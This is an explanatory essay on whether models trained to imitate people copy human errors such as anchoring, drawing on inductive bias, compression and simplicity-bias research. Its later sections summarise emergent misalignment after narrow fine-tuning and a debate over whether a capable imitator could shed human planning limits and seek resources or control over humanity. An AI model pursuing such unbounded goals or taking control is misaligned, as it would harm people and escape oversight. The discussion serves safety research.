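# Inductive Bias and the Copying of Human Errors by Models Trained to Imitate People

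## Imitation, inductive bias and human quirks

Imitation learning means training a system (the imitation learner) to reproduce the behavior of a demonstrator, usually a person. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, start out as imitation learners because their training begins with predicting text that people wrote. Some human errors come from how people learn and think rather than from anything in the world, and a system that learns differently might not copy them.

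Anchoring is a well-known error of this sort, in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimates toward it, even if the number is irrelevant. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they reported a median estimate of 25 from people who got a 10 and 45 from people who got a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, participants still showed anchoring on 14 of 18 items after the experimenters explained it and asked them to avoid it. Anchoring also occurs outside the laboratory, though more weakly. For *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*,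 Bornmann and Ganser (2025) surveyed 12,041 researchers about papers they had once cited, and showed some of them a random access code between 1 and 99. Each ten-point increase in the code raised the paper's rating by at most one point on a 100-point scale.

Now suppose someone trains a model on thousands of answers to the wheel question, with the wheel numbers included. If the model's job is to predict people, it should say 45 after a 65, because the wheel number is a good predictor of what the next person will say, even though it is no evidence about Africa. It is much less clear what the model should do after a starting number of 1,000, which appears in none of the records.

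### Imitation learning

The simplest method is behavioural cloning. An engineer collects records of situations and the demonstrator's action in each, then trains the model to give the recorded action a high probability in each situation. Large-scale robot control relies mainly on this method, according to Park and Levine (2026) in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*. Next-word prediction is also behavioural cloning, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) explain in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

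This procedure does not separate skill from error. If a person fumbles a grasp and then recovers, the fumble becomes training data too. Park and Levine wrote scripts to stand in for human demonstrators in a robot simulator, and they included occasional mistakes and recoveries, along with the smooth, history-dependent movements they consider typical of people.

However, the data do not fully determine what a model learns. On two of the simulated tasks, models that chose one action at a time from the current state failed almost completely, while models that committed to 25 actions at a time succeeded far more often. Both kinds of model had an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations, so a shortage of data cannot explain the failure.

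An imitation learner can also make errors that no demonstrator made. Rohatgi and colleagues note that if the learner can represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, its behaviour converges on the demonstrator's with more data, however long the sequence of actions. Otherwise, small mismatches can compound over the sequence, as when a self-driving car trained on human driving slowly drifts off the road.

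### How language models are trained

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) likens the result to "a sophisticated autocomplete feature". All later training is called post-training, and only part of it is imitation.

*Controllable AI* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as continued training on the same prediction objective with a much smaller set of example responses. The model is still imitating people, but now they are selected demonstrators. In preference training, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the model learns from a ranking of candidate answers instead of a single curated answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and a reward scores them, based either on human preferences or on an automatic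 check, such as whether a sum is correct. Such a reward does not measure how closely the model resembles a person, though human habits can still get in through the raters' tastes.

The Allen Institute for AI has documented one such process from end to end in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). It pretrained its models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" them on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then trained them to handle long documents. For the larger model these stages took about 47 of 56 days, and post-training took the other nine. Imitation therefore accounts for most of the computing time. But the models do not imitate only people, since the fine-tuning data include machine-generated examples of step-by-step reasoning. Because a chatbot trained this way goes through all these stages, an investigator cannot tell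 from its behaviour alone which one led it to make or avoid a human error.

### Inductive bias

Any finite set of examples fits many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it settle on one of them. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give a simple case in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* Two learners are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid. One guesses that "3,4 -> 5" is also valid, because it leans towards counting along the number line. The other guesses "3,4 -> 3", because it leans towards strings that share characters with the example. (A learner biased towards addition would guess "3,4 -> 7".) All three guesses are consistent with the example.

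The same thing happens with the wheel. Take the two medians as data: a 10 on the wheel goes with an estimate of 25, and a 65 goes with 45. One learner draws a straight line through the points:

estimate = 21.4 + 0.36 × wheel number

Another learner answers 25 for low wheel numbers and 45 for high ones. Both learners fit the data perfectly. For a starting number of 1,000, the straight line gives an absurd estimate of about 385 per cent, while the low-or-high rule still gives 45. A number that far from the records is out of distribution, meaning that the training data do not determine the answer, so it depends on the learner's inductive bias.

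People seem to follow neither rule. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* describes how a person starts from a number that comes to mind and adjusts it until the estimate looks plausible, which tends to make the adjustment too small. Its experiments used starting numbers that people had generated themselves, so the account may not apply to numbers from the wheel. If it does, someone starting from 1,000 would come down to the highest percentage that seemed believable and stop there. An imitation learner would have to learn something like that process, rather than just fit a curve to the recorded answers, to match people on starting numbers it had not seen in training.

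People and language models probably have different inductive biases. Griffiths and colleagues note that a person learns language from an estimated 10 million to 100 million words, while a model needs trillions. They read this gap as evidence that models lack human-like inductive biases. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, explains the difference by where the biases come from. Survival and reproduction shaped human biases, including the shortcuts that save effort when attention is scarce, while a model's biases come from its prediction objective, design and training text.

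Griffiths and colleagues also stress that a pretrained network can have quite different biases from one trained from scratch. Pretraining on human text could therefore give a model some human-like biases, which it would carry into everything it learns afterwards.

### Three kinds of human error

Some errors are random slips, such as a mistyped letter or a digit read off the wrong line. They vary from person to person and day to day. A model that predicts many people gives any particular slip a small probability, so it makes slips occasionally if it samples its answers at random and hardly ever if it gives the most likely answer. Few people dispute this, and slips play little part in what follows.

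Other errors are common mistakes in people's writing, such as popular misconceptions, misquotations and folk remedies. These are easy to imitate because they recur in the text in similar words. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 snapshots of language models taken during pretraining. Three factors explained up to 98% of the variation in how the models treated individual words: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close it is in meaning to the context. The models were small by today's standards, with at most 12 billion parameters. Still, models that depend so heavily on these factors should pick up a mistake that thousands of writers repeat in nearly the same phrase.

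Human quirks are regular features of behaviour that come from how people learn or think and do not reflect the task or the world. Anchoring is one example. Another is that most people, when asked, say that more English words begin with *r* than have it in third place, although the third place is more common. Tversky and Kahneman explain this error by suggesting that people find it easier to search their memory by first letter. A language model has no such memory to search, and it was trained on an enormous number of words with *r* in third place.

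Ordinary writing also rarely records what caused a quirk. A written estimate seldom comes with a note of the number its writer had just seen, even if that number pulled the estimate towards it. Most anchored judgements must therefore resemble random variation in the training data. This is a reason to expect models to have trouble learning quirks from general text, but a weaker one when researchers train them on experimental records that include the numbers participants saw.

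Widespread mistakes and quirks are hard to separate, because a quirk can produce a mistake that people then write down. *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which Chapman and Chapman gave untrained judges information on imaginary mental patients, each with a diagnosis and a drawing of a person. The judges greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes. Their error reproduced existing clinical lore, and they kept making it even when the records showed the opposite. A model can learn this lore from text, but that does not show whether it would misjudge new records with symptoms and drawings that no clinician has written about.

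### Four routes to the same error

If a model generates the claim that suspicious patients draw peculiar eyes, it may have copied this error from its training data. In that case, cleaning the data would remove the error.

The model may instead have the same bias as the judges. Tversky and Kahneman thought the judges had mistaken a strong association between two ideas for a frequent pairing of two events. A learner that relies on closeness of meaning, as the models of Michaelov and colleagues did, might err in the same direction without copying anyone. That would be a shared-bias error, which a model makes because of how it learns, whether or not the error appears in its data.

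A third possibility is that the task pushes any learner toward the same error. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in rising order. The correct answer is 40,320. Anyone who multiplies the first few numbers and then extrapolates too cautiously will guess too low, and lower still when the small numbers come first. A model that has to answer at once, with no room for working, faces much the same problem. Some anchoring may also come from the task, since a number in a question is often a hint from the person asking. Bornmann and Ganser observe that this cannot explain why a random access code pulls answers toward it.

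Finally, a model can acquire the error in post-training, from example answers that contain it or from raters who share the quirk and reward it. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate this route from the influence of pretraining. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds, and scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases. The scores grouped more by pretrained model than by instruction data, which suggests that the instruction data was not the main source of the biases. On a measure of how tightly groups hold together, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no grouping, sorting by pretrained model gave 0.10 and sorting by instruction data gave 0.03. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

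The result counts against instruction data as the main source, but 0.10 indicates only loose grouping, and these are small models from several years ago. The experiment also didn't vary human ratings or rewards, which are more likely to introduce a rater's quirk. Nor does it separate the other three routes, because OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in pretraining text. If the bias comes from pretraining, the model could have copied it, or the model's own way of learning could have produced it.

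### Accuracy and error patterns

A person and a model can get the same score while making different errors. Suppose each answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. They might miss the same 20 questions or entirely different ones, and if their errors were unrelated, they would miss about four of the same questions. Even on those four, they might give different wrong answers. A learner's error pattern is which items it gets wrong and what it answers instead, and the score gives almost no information about it. Griffiths and colleagues therefore want comparisons of people and networks to cover error patterns, response times and uncertainty as well as accuracy.

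A matching error pattern is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a matching score, but it does not show how the model came to make those errors. Lin calls the inference from matching behaviour to a shared mechanism the "alignment as explanation" fallacy. A model that had memorised the wheel records would reproduce human anchoring on the wheel question perfectly without sharing the mechanism that produced people's answers.

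Asking whether imitation learners pick up human quirks therefore means asking both whether a model learns a quirk where its training data contain it and whether the quirk extends to cases the data leave out. In people, anchoring does extend to different cases. Tversky and Kahneman found that a number from a wheel pulled people's answers to a question about Africa, and half a century later an access code had the same effect on scientists rating one another's papers. A model trained only on the wheel records could answer every wheel question as people do, including answering 45 after a 65, and still ignore the code when rating the papers.

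## What the training objective settles and what it leaves to the learner

The training score depends only on situations that occur in the data. For those situations, the single best answer is to predict what people do, mistakes included. A model that anchors on wheel questions and ignores access codes can still have the best possible score if access codes never occur in the data. Inductive bias matters when there are too few data, when the model is too small to hold everything in them, and when a situation never comes up.

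### The loss and its minimum

For each example, an imitation learner assigns a probability to every possible human action. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what the person did. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so it is one bit if the model gave that action a probability of 1/2 and three bits if it gave it 1/8.

Let *p* be the distribution of human actions in a situation and *q* the model's prediction. The expected loss, averaged over situations, has two parts:

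expected loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a) / q(a)]

H(p) is the entropy of human behaviour, or how much people vary in the same situation. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, call it the irreducible part of the loss, since no model can lower it. D(p‖q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits from predicting with *q* instead of *p*. It is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches the human one. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the same result in terms of data compression, that in the long run the shortest average code uses the distribution that generated the data. The formula contains neither the correct answer nor the learner's inductive bias.

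Suppose that in a simplified wheel experiment, 70% of people give a high estimate after a 65 and 30% do after a 10. The two numbers come up equally often, and the correct answer to the question about Africa is low. A model that reproduces these percentages has a loss of 0.88 bits per answer, all of it entropy. A model that ignores the wheel and always gives a high estimate a 50% chance has a loss of 1 bit, of which 0.12 bits are divergence. A model that is 99% confident in the correct answer has by far the highest loss of the three, about 3.3 bits.

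The result changes if the records leave out the wheel number, as ordinary writing usually does. The best available prediction is then 50% for everyone, and the entropy rises to 1 bit. That entropy now includes the 0.12 bits the model could have gained by learning about anchoring, so learning about it no longer improves the model's predictions.

### When a quirk is worth learning

The expected loss describes an unlimited supply of data. When data is finite, a rule's complexity has to be weighed against how well it fits, and the minimum description length principle does this by treating learning as compression. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) gives the quantity to minimise as |H| + |D:H|, where |H| is the number of bits needed to describe the model and |D:H| is the number needed to describe the data using the model. The second term is the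 ordinary prediction loss, summed over the data.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, take the average of this quantity over possible datasets. Entropy is the same for every model, so it drops out of the comparison, leaving

total cost = bits to describe the model + n × D(p‖q)

where *n* is the number of examples. The first term is a fixed cost and the second grows with the data.

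Now compare two models that differ only in whether they include a certain human quirk. Including it adds K bits to the description of the model. The quirk shows up in a fraction f of the examples, and each time it does, the model that includes it saves d bits. The model has to store the rule only once, but the savings recur, so including the quirk gives the shorter total when

n × f × d > K

If a quirk appears in one example in 1,000 and saves 3 bits each time, the model with the quirk typically gives the human answer eight times the probability that the model without it does. If K is 30, the quirk is worth learning after 10,000 examples, or ten appearances. If K is 3,000, it is worth learning after 1,000,000 examples, or 1,000 appearances.

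In Bayesian terms, a quirk that takes K bits to describe has a prior probability of 2 to the power −K, so a 30-bit quirk starts at odds of about one in a billion. Each appearance multiplies the odds by about eight, so ten appearances bring them to roughly even.

K depends on the quirk, on what the learner already contains and on which rules it can easily express, so the two values above could belong to two learners facing the same quirk. If both trained on the same data, with between 10,000 and 1,000,000 examples, the learner with the lower K would show the quirk and the other would not. If the quirk appeared in one example in ten instead, even the learner with the higher K would need only 10,000 examples. Almost any learner with enough data should therefore pick up frequent quirks, while its inductive bias matters much more for rare ones.

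Weak quirks also take more data to learn. Modeling anchoring in the simplified wheel experiment improves prediction by 0.12 bits per answer, so a learner would need about 250 wheel questions to offset a penalty of 30 bits, and about 25,000 to offset one of 3,000 bits. The size of a laboratory dataset could easily fall between those two counts.

### Testing the account on real networks

Marty and colleagues tested whether networks switch from one feature to another when the arithmetic predicts they will. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, using images with up to three clues: the digit's shape, its colour, and a small watermark from a set of arbitrary patterns. Colour was easy to learn but less reliable. The watermarks were highly predictive, but a network had to memorise the patterns to use them.

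In one set of experiments, the networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. In another, they switched from shape to watermarks, and a larger bank of watermarks delayed the switch. The researchers estimated description lengths from networks trained on one clue at a time and used these lengths to predict the dataset size at which each switch would happen. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. However, the theory predicts an abrupt switch between clues, whereas the real networks used a mixture of both around the switch.

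The watermark resembles a quirk in that it helps with prediction and has nothing to do with the digit. The condition would still be hard to apply to human quirks, as the method shows. Marty and colleagues measured a feature's complexity by adding up the extra loss a network incurs before it has finished learning that feature, so a simple feature is one the network learns quickly. To find K for anchoring, someone would have to train a network on anchored answers and measure how fast it learned, and the result would apply only to that kind of network.

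They also suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn, since a pretrained model already contains some of the necessary structure. This could matter a lot for human quirks. A model that has read many descriptions of anchoring, or much text shaped by it, may need only a few more bits of information to apply it to a new set of records.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tested a similar trade-off in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In one task, the model had to predict the next ball drawn from an urn, given the previous draws. It could memorise the urns used in training, which gave the lower loss, or estimate the mix of balls from those draws, which was simpler and also worked for new urns. The models often began with the simpler strategy and later moved to memorising. A formula with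 a loss term, a complexity term and three fitted parameters closely predicted the models' outputs across three kinds of task. In the urn task, the mean rank correlation between the formula's predictions and the models' outputs was 0.97.

In the formula, evidence grew more slowly than the amount of training, in proportion to N^(1 − α), where N is the number of training steps and α describes how quickly the loss falls. If α were 0.2, a complexity term 100 times as large would take about 316 times as much training to overcome. Real learners may therefore take much longer to pick up complex quirks than the simple condition based on n × f × d suggests. But wider networks penalised complexity less, so larger models may pick up complex quirks sooner than small ones.

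### The simplicity bias of neural networks

Standard training mainly maximises the fit to the data, as *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* points out, and does not penalise complexity. If networks still behave as though complexity were penalised, the cause must be their architecture or the way training searches for a solution.

Since at least 2017, researchers have reported that networks favour simple functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues give some of the best recent evidence that this preference comes from the architecture. They studied functions of seven binary inputs, of which there are 2 to the power 128. When they set a network's weights at random 100 million times, the probability of getting a particular function fell roughly as 2 to the power −K, where K was the function's estimated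 description length. The network therefore had a simplicity prior, an inductive bias towards rules with short descriptions, before any training.

They then trained networks on half of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other half. A learner that picked at random among all the functions fitting the training half did no better than chance, while the networks did well when the target function was simple. When the researchers weakened the simplicity bias by starting with larger random weights, the networks did significantly worse on simple targets, which makes it hard to credit the good performance to some other feature of the networks. The bias also led to errors, because with ordinary starting weights the function that training reached most often was typically simpler than the true one. A network like this, trained on limited records of human behaviour, would tend to leave out complications,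 which may include quirks.

The Bayesian picture is only approximate. Mingard and colleagues found that it captured the dominant behaviour of networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the loss, but they expected some smaller deviations from it. Exact Bayesian inference with a uniform prior over weights would amount to drawing networks at random and keeping one that fits all the training data. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) measured how large the difference can be by estimating the typical accuracy of such a network and comparing it with that of a network trained by gradient descent.

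With 30 images of handwritten digits, the basic random network got 28.5% of new images right and the trained one 58.7%. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. So gradient descent adds a bias of its own, which matters most when data are scarce. Data on a rare quirk are also scarce, because few examples bear on it even in a huge dataset. Pakman and colleagues used small networks whose weights could take only two values, so the size of the gap may be very different in a language model.

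The strength of the simplicity bias also varies with architecture. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings of bits after flipping some of the bits at random, but took the labels from the original strings. They measured simplicity by sensitivity, which is how readily a function's output changes when one input bit does. Transformers favour low-sensitivity functions more strongly than LSTMs, an older type of network. On some standard functions this helped, and the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs. On randomly chosen functions, the best rule for noisy inputs was often simpler than the true one, and transformers typically predicted the corrupted data almost as well as possible but got the true rule wrong.

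Records of human behaviour are noisy in much the same way, since they may misstate or omit what a person had just seen. A transformer could predict such records nearly as well as possible without learning the quirk that produced them.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons, a simpler kind of network. The task was to learn whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of a string's bits was odd or even, a rule that gets harder to learn as the string gets longer. Transformers handled noise better but had trouble learning the complex rules, even when these were highly predictive and there was plenty of data. The simpler networks improved steadily as the data grew. With a fixed number of training steps, giving a transformer more distinct examples could make it less accurate, because it learned more slowly. A transformer therefore needs enough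 training as well as enough data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings.

Paren also notes that researchers don't agree on what "simple" means. Some mean a short program, some a function that changes slowly as its input changes, and others a function that a small model can learn. These measures probably agree in many cases, but they may not rank anchoring, the error about words with *r* and a preference for suspicious-looking eyes in the same order. There is strong evidence for a simplicity bias, but we can't yet tell from it which human quirks are simple for a language model.

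### Limited capacity

So far, more data has always been enough in the end. That assumes the model has room for everything worth learning.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) tested how many facts models could recall from invented biographies mixed into ordinary web text. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, a model with 70 million parameters remembered almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Above a threshold of roughly 30%, its recall rose quickly. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on a larger set of biographies, recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the data, but 80% of the facts when they made up 40%.

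Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem. A model with limited capacity does best by storing whatever reduces the loss most per unit of space, and below the threshold the web text does this better than the biographies. Whether the model learns a quirk therefore depends on the ratio f × d / K rather than the total saving. The quirk with K = 30 saves 100 times as much per bit of storage as the one with K = 3,000. If the cut-off lies between their ratios, the model never learns the quirk with K = 3,000, however long it trains.

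Biographies are an extreme case because every fact is arbitrary, whereas a quirk like anchoring is one regularity that runs through many examples. But the researchers saw the same sudden thresholds when models had to learn a general rule, how to calculate the slope of a line. Pan and colleagues also found that models learn common facts first and that small models fail on rare facts however long they train. The thresholds fall as models grow, so capacity probably limits today's largest models less than it limited those in the experiments. Limited capacity should still affect rare and complicated quirks first.

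### Situations the data never cover

A situation that never occurs in training contributes nothing to the expected loss, and more examples of other situations do not help directly.

Turning English statements into questions is a standard test case. "The dog does bark" becomes "Does the dog bark?" A learner could get this right by moving the first "does" to the front, or the one that belongs to the main verb. The two rules produce different questions from "The dog that does bark does bite". Moving the first "does" gives "Does the dog that bark does bite?", and moving the main one gives "Does the dog that does bark bite?", which is what an English speaker would say.

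*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes models whose training questions all fit both rules and whose test questions fit only one. When the rules competed, training runs with different random seeds (which set details such as the starting weights) gave inconsistent results. Including more training sentences with one clause nested inside another made the models more likely to follow the main-verb rule.

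Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar split in arithmetic. They trained hundreds of small transformers on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly, although only the random seed differed between runs. Models with a single layer failed on the longer sums despite perfect accuracy at the lengths they had trained on. A network's behavior outside its training data can therefore depend on its design and sometimes on chance.

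The same can happen with a quirk. "Move the estimate towards the wheel number" and "move the estimate towards any number the person has just seen" fit the wheel records equally well. Both save the same number of bits on every example, so n × f × d is equal and the rules differ only in K. A million more wheel records would make the model better at wheel questions without favouring either rule.

A pretrained model may find a broad rule simpler to learn than a narrow one. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* examines language models fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow subject. The models could have learned to behave badly on that subject alone, but they tended to become harmful across many unrelated ones, which surveyed experts had not predicted. According to *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a summary of the work, the general solution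 fitted the training data better than the narrow one for a weight change of the same size. Adding a penalty during training produced the narrow solution, but the model returned to the general one when training continued without the penalty. An imitation learner might therefore either confine a human quirk to the situations in which people show it or spread it to others.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the general problem using the "wrong prior". As *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains his argument, a network fitted directly to data relies on its own biases in new situations, and these biases determine whether it gives accurate answers or the ones people would like best. Christiano proposes having people make predictions for a random sample of the new situations and training the network on those, so that it only has to fill in the gaps between human answers. For the wheel,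 that would mean collecting some ratings from scientists who had seen an access code.

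## Disputed predictions about highly capable imitators

A learner with a simplicity prior tends to leave out complications that rarely improve its predictions. These may include the limits on human planning, such as looking only so far ahead and often settling for a result that is good enough. Researchers disagree about whether a very capable imitation learner would reproduce those limits. They have debated this mainly as a question of AI safety, because a system that planned like a person but without those limits could be dangerous. Their arguments also lead to different predictions about which human errors a model should make.

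### Krueger's argument

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, starts from the premise that people make many of their decisions by planning. A flexible model with a simplicity prior, trained to imitate those decisions, should therefore learn a good approximation of the planning process, because that process is much shorter to describe than a long list of decisions. The approximation probably won't be exact, so Krueger concludes that the model might plan towards aims that differ from the person's, and that it would then be likely to have instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, which help with almost any aim.

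In Krueger's example, the model might infer a person's planning process but leave out a bound on it. The person may plan over a limited number of steps, or have a bounded utility function, which means that the utility they assign to outcomes cannot rise above a certain level.

Suppose a shopkeeper orders whatever will earn the most over the next week, and every recorded order is for fresh food that spoils within days. The shorter rule "order whatever will earn the most" gives the same orders, so a learner with a simplicity prior will prefer it. When the learner first has to order tinned food, it might buy several years' supply.

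A few records of tinned food would change this. If the one-week limit takes 20 bits to describe and saves 3 bits on each order of tins, it becomes worth learning after seven such orders, which save 21 bits in total.

Krueger gives three reasons why the argument might fail. The model may lack information that people have about their situation, so the best available prediction could look very different from their planning. The mistakes in the approximation may be fairly harmless. Engineers could also restrict the type of model so that it cannot plan.

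In a later discussion of the post, Krueger explained that the worry was about superhuman planning, and that a neural network might discover planning in general before it learned the human restrictions, with a dangerous period in between. The transformers that Wurgaft and colleagues trained did often begin with a simpler strategy, but they then moved to a more complex one. The dangerous period should therefore end with more training, unless the data lack the cases that reveal the restrictions.

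### Cohen and Hutter's reply

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) restates the argument in a stronger form. In this version, "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would", so the learner will probably find that some human actions are most simply described as optimal, and it will then act optimally in similar situations. Acting optimally typically means gaining complete control over humanity to direct all available resources towards X.

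One objection is that a predictor has to fit the whole dataset. Even if some recorded decisions happen to be optimal, a model that acts like a person in most contexts and optimally in a few would be cumbersome, because it would have to specify the exceptions and a goal for each. A dataset of only optimal decisions would avoid this difficulty, but people generally can't tell which decisions are optimal, so it is unclear how anyone would build one.

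They also point out that no human has ever acted optimally in the extreme sense of taking over the world just to be sure of succeeding. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from a planner that would. In their view, Krueger's argument confuses the competence shown in careful, goal-directed human work, which the training data contain, with the unlimited pursuit of a goal, which is absent from the data.

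One objection is that the human rule and the unlimited rule may differ by only a small edit, so a messy learner could settle on the wrong one. Cohen and Hutter reply that training scores each rule on its own fit to the data, regardless of how well similar rules fit. If a small edit explains the data better, an advanced learner will probably make it.

Their position has some formal support. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) studied an imitator that starts with no knowledge and can ask the demonstrator what to do, but does so less and less often. They proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability with the imitator acting has an upper limit. Language models don't normally ask a person for the next word, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them directly.

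Krueger's catastrophe scenario requires human limits to leave almost no trace in the data. This is hard to believe for limits on planning, since nearly every human decision is evidence that people do not plan in extreme ways. Cohen and Hutter's argument requires the limits to hold in new situations as well as familiar ones, and it is less secure there. No one has ever had the power to control humanity, so the data contain no example of a person who had it and declined to use it. They argue that very few people would accept human extinction, which is plausible, but it is a judgement about how people would behave in a situation nobody has been in.

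The reply also applies only to systems that imitate. Cohen and Hutter think that agents trained by reinforcement learning to plan over the long term are dangerous, and today's chatbots go through reinforcement learning after pretraining. During this stage, developers commonly penalise a chatbot for moving too far from the pretrained model's predictions. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue that this penalty is unreliable when the pretrained model is a Bayesian imitator. So a safe imitation learner could still become the starting point for an unsafe agent.

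### Small departures from human planning

The reply is much weaker against small departures. A planner that looked slightly further ahead than people do, or was swayed slightly less by irrelevant numbers, would agree with people on almost every record. It could leave out the same human limit everywhere, so it would need no list of exceptions and its rule would be shorter than the human one. An advanced learner would add the limit only if the data contained enough cases to justify it. If the shopkeeper's one-week limit affected one order in 1,000 and including it saved a tenth of a bit each time, the learner would need about 200,000 orders to make up the 20 bits. A model that left out the limit would probably be harmless, but its error pattern would differ from a person's.

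*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) similarly proposes that, in economic games, language models compute only the baseline from classical game theory, while people's choices also include a correction, written δ. In a common version of the beauty contest, for example, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do so, they all pick 0. This is the Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Models choose closer to the equilibrium than people do.

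Other results in the same paper fit this account less well. Models divide money more fairly than people do in the dictator game, where one player decides how much to give the other, and they cooperate more in versions of the prisoner's dilemma. A purely self-interested player would give nothing in the first game and defect in a single round of the second, so the models' choices are further from that baseline than people's are. Post-training may have made the models more generous, but the comparison does not establish this. The paper also cites a model whose answers became 36% more aligned with the distribution of human answers after fine-tuning on past social-science experiments, so models can learn at least part of what is missing when the training data include it.

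*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compares people with models on experiments from operations management, such as ordering stock and forecasting demand. On average, the models' decisions were closer to optimal. One experiment measured how strongly forecasters reacted to the latest result, using a smoothing factor α:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (latest result − old forecast)

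The best α is 0 in a stable environment, where the latest result is mostly noise, and 0.94 in an unstable one, where the latest result is informative.

| Forecaster | α, stable | α, unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0 | 0.94 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Every model was closer to the optimum than people in the stable environment and further from it in the unstable one. A simpler description is that the models reacted less than people in both environments, which helped them only when the right response was to do nothing. A learner that differed from people only in lacking one of their limitations would have done better in both. These models are also several generations old.

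### Predicting people and being one

Cohen and Hutter think that training a model to predict people keeps its behaviour close to human behaviour. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning of extinction from AI, drew a very different conclusion from the same training objective. He argued that predicting a text from what came before can be much harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer multiplied 89 by 97 and wrote the product, 8,633, before the factors. A model that has seen only 8,633 must factor it to predict what comes next, and factoring gets harder far more quickly than multiplying as the primes grow. Similarly, predicting the results section of a scientific paper can require knowing how the experiment came out.

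Yudkowsky argues that a model learns to predict human errors, which is different from being prone to them. An actor who knew someone well enough could play that person, mistakes included, without being equally error-prone. Yudkowsky thinks it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as people do, because their task is different from being human, and harder.

Paul Christiano agreed that models are best seen as predictors and that they would become much smarter than people in the limit. But real systems were nowhere near perfect prediction, so he thought the difficulty of perfect prediction revealed little about them. An analogy from the same discussion is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's next move in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the code, but a player who wins a third of the time is probably just guessing.

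Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict people or by predicting how they reason. Suppose it has to forecast how a news story will end. It could answer directly, or it could predict the reasoning of a person who works through the question step by step. If the step-by-step approach does better, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that work for people, and it could then copy faulty steps too.

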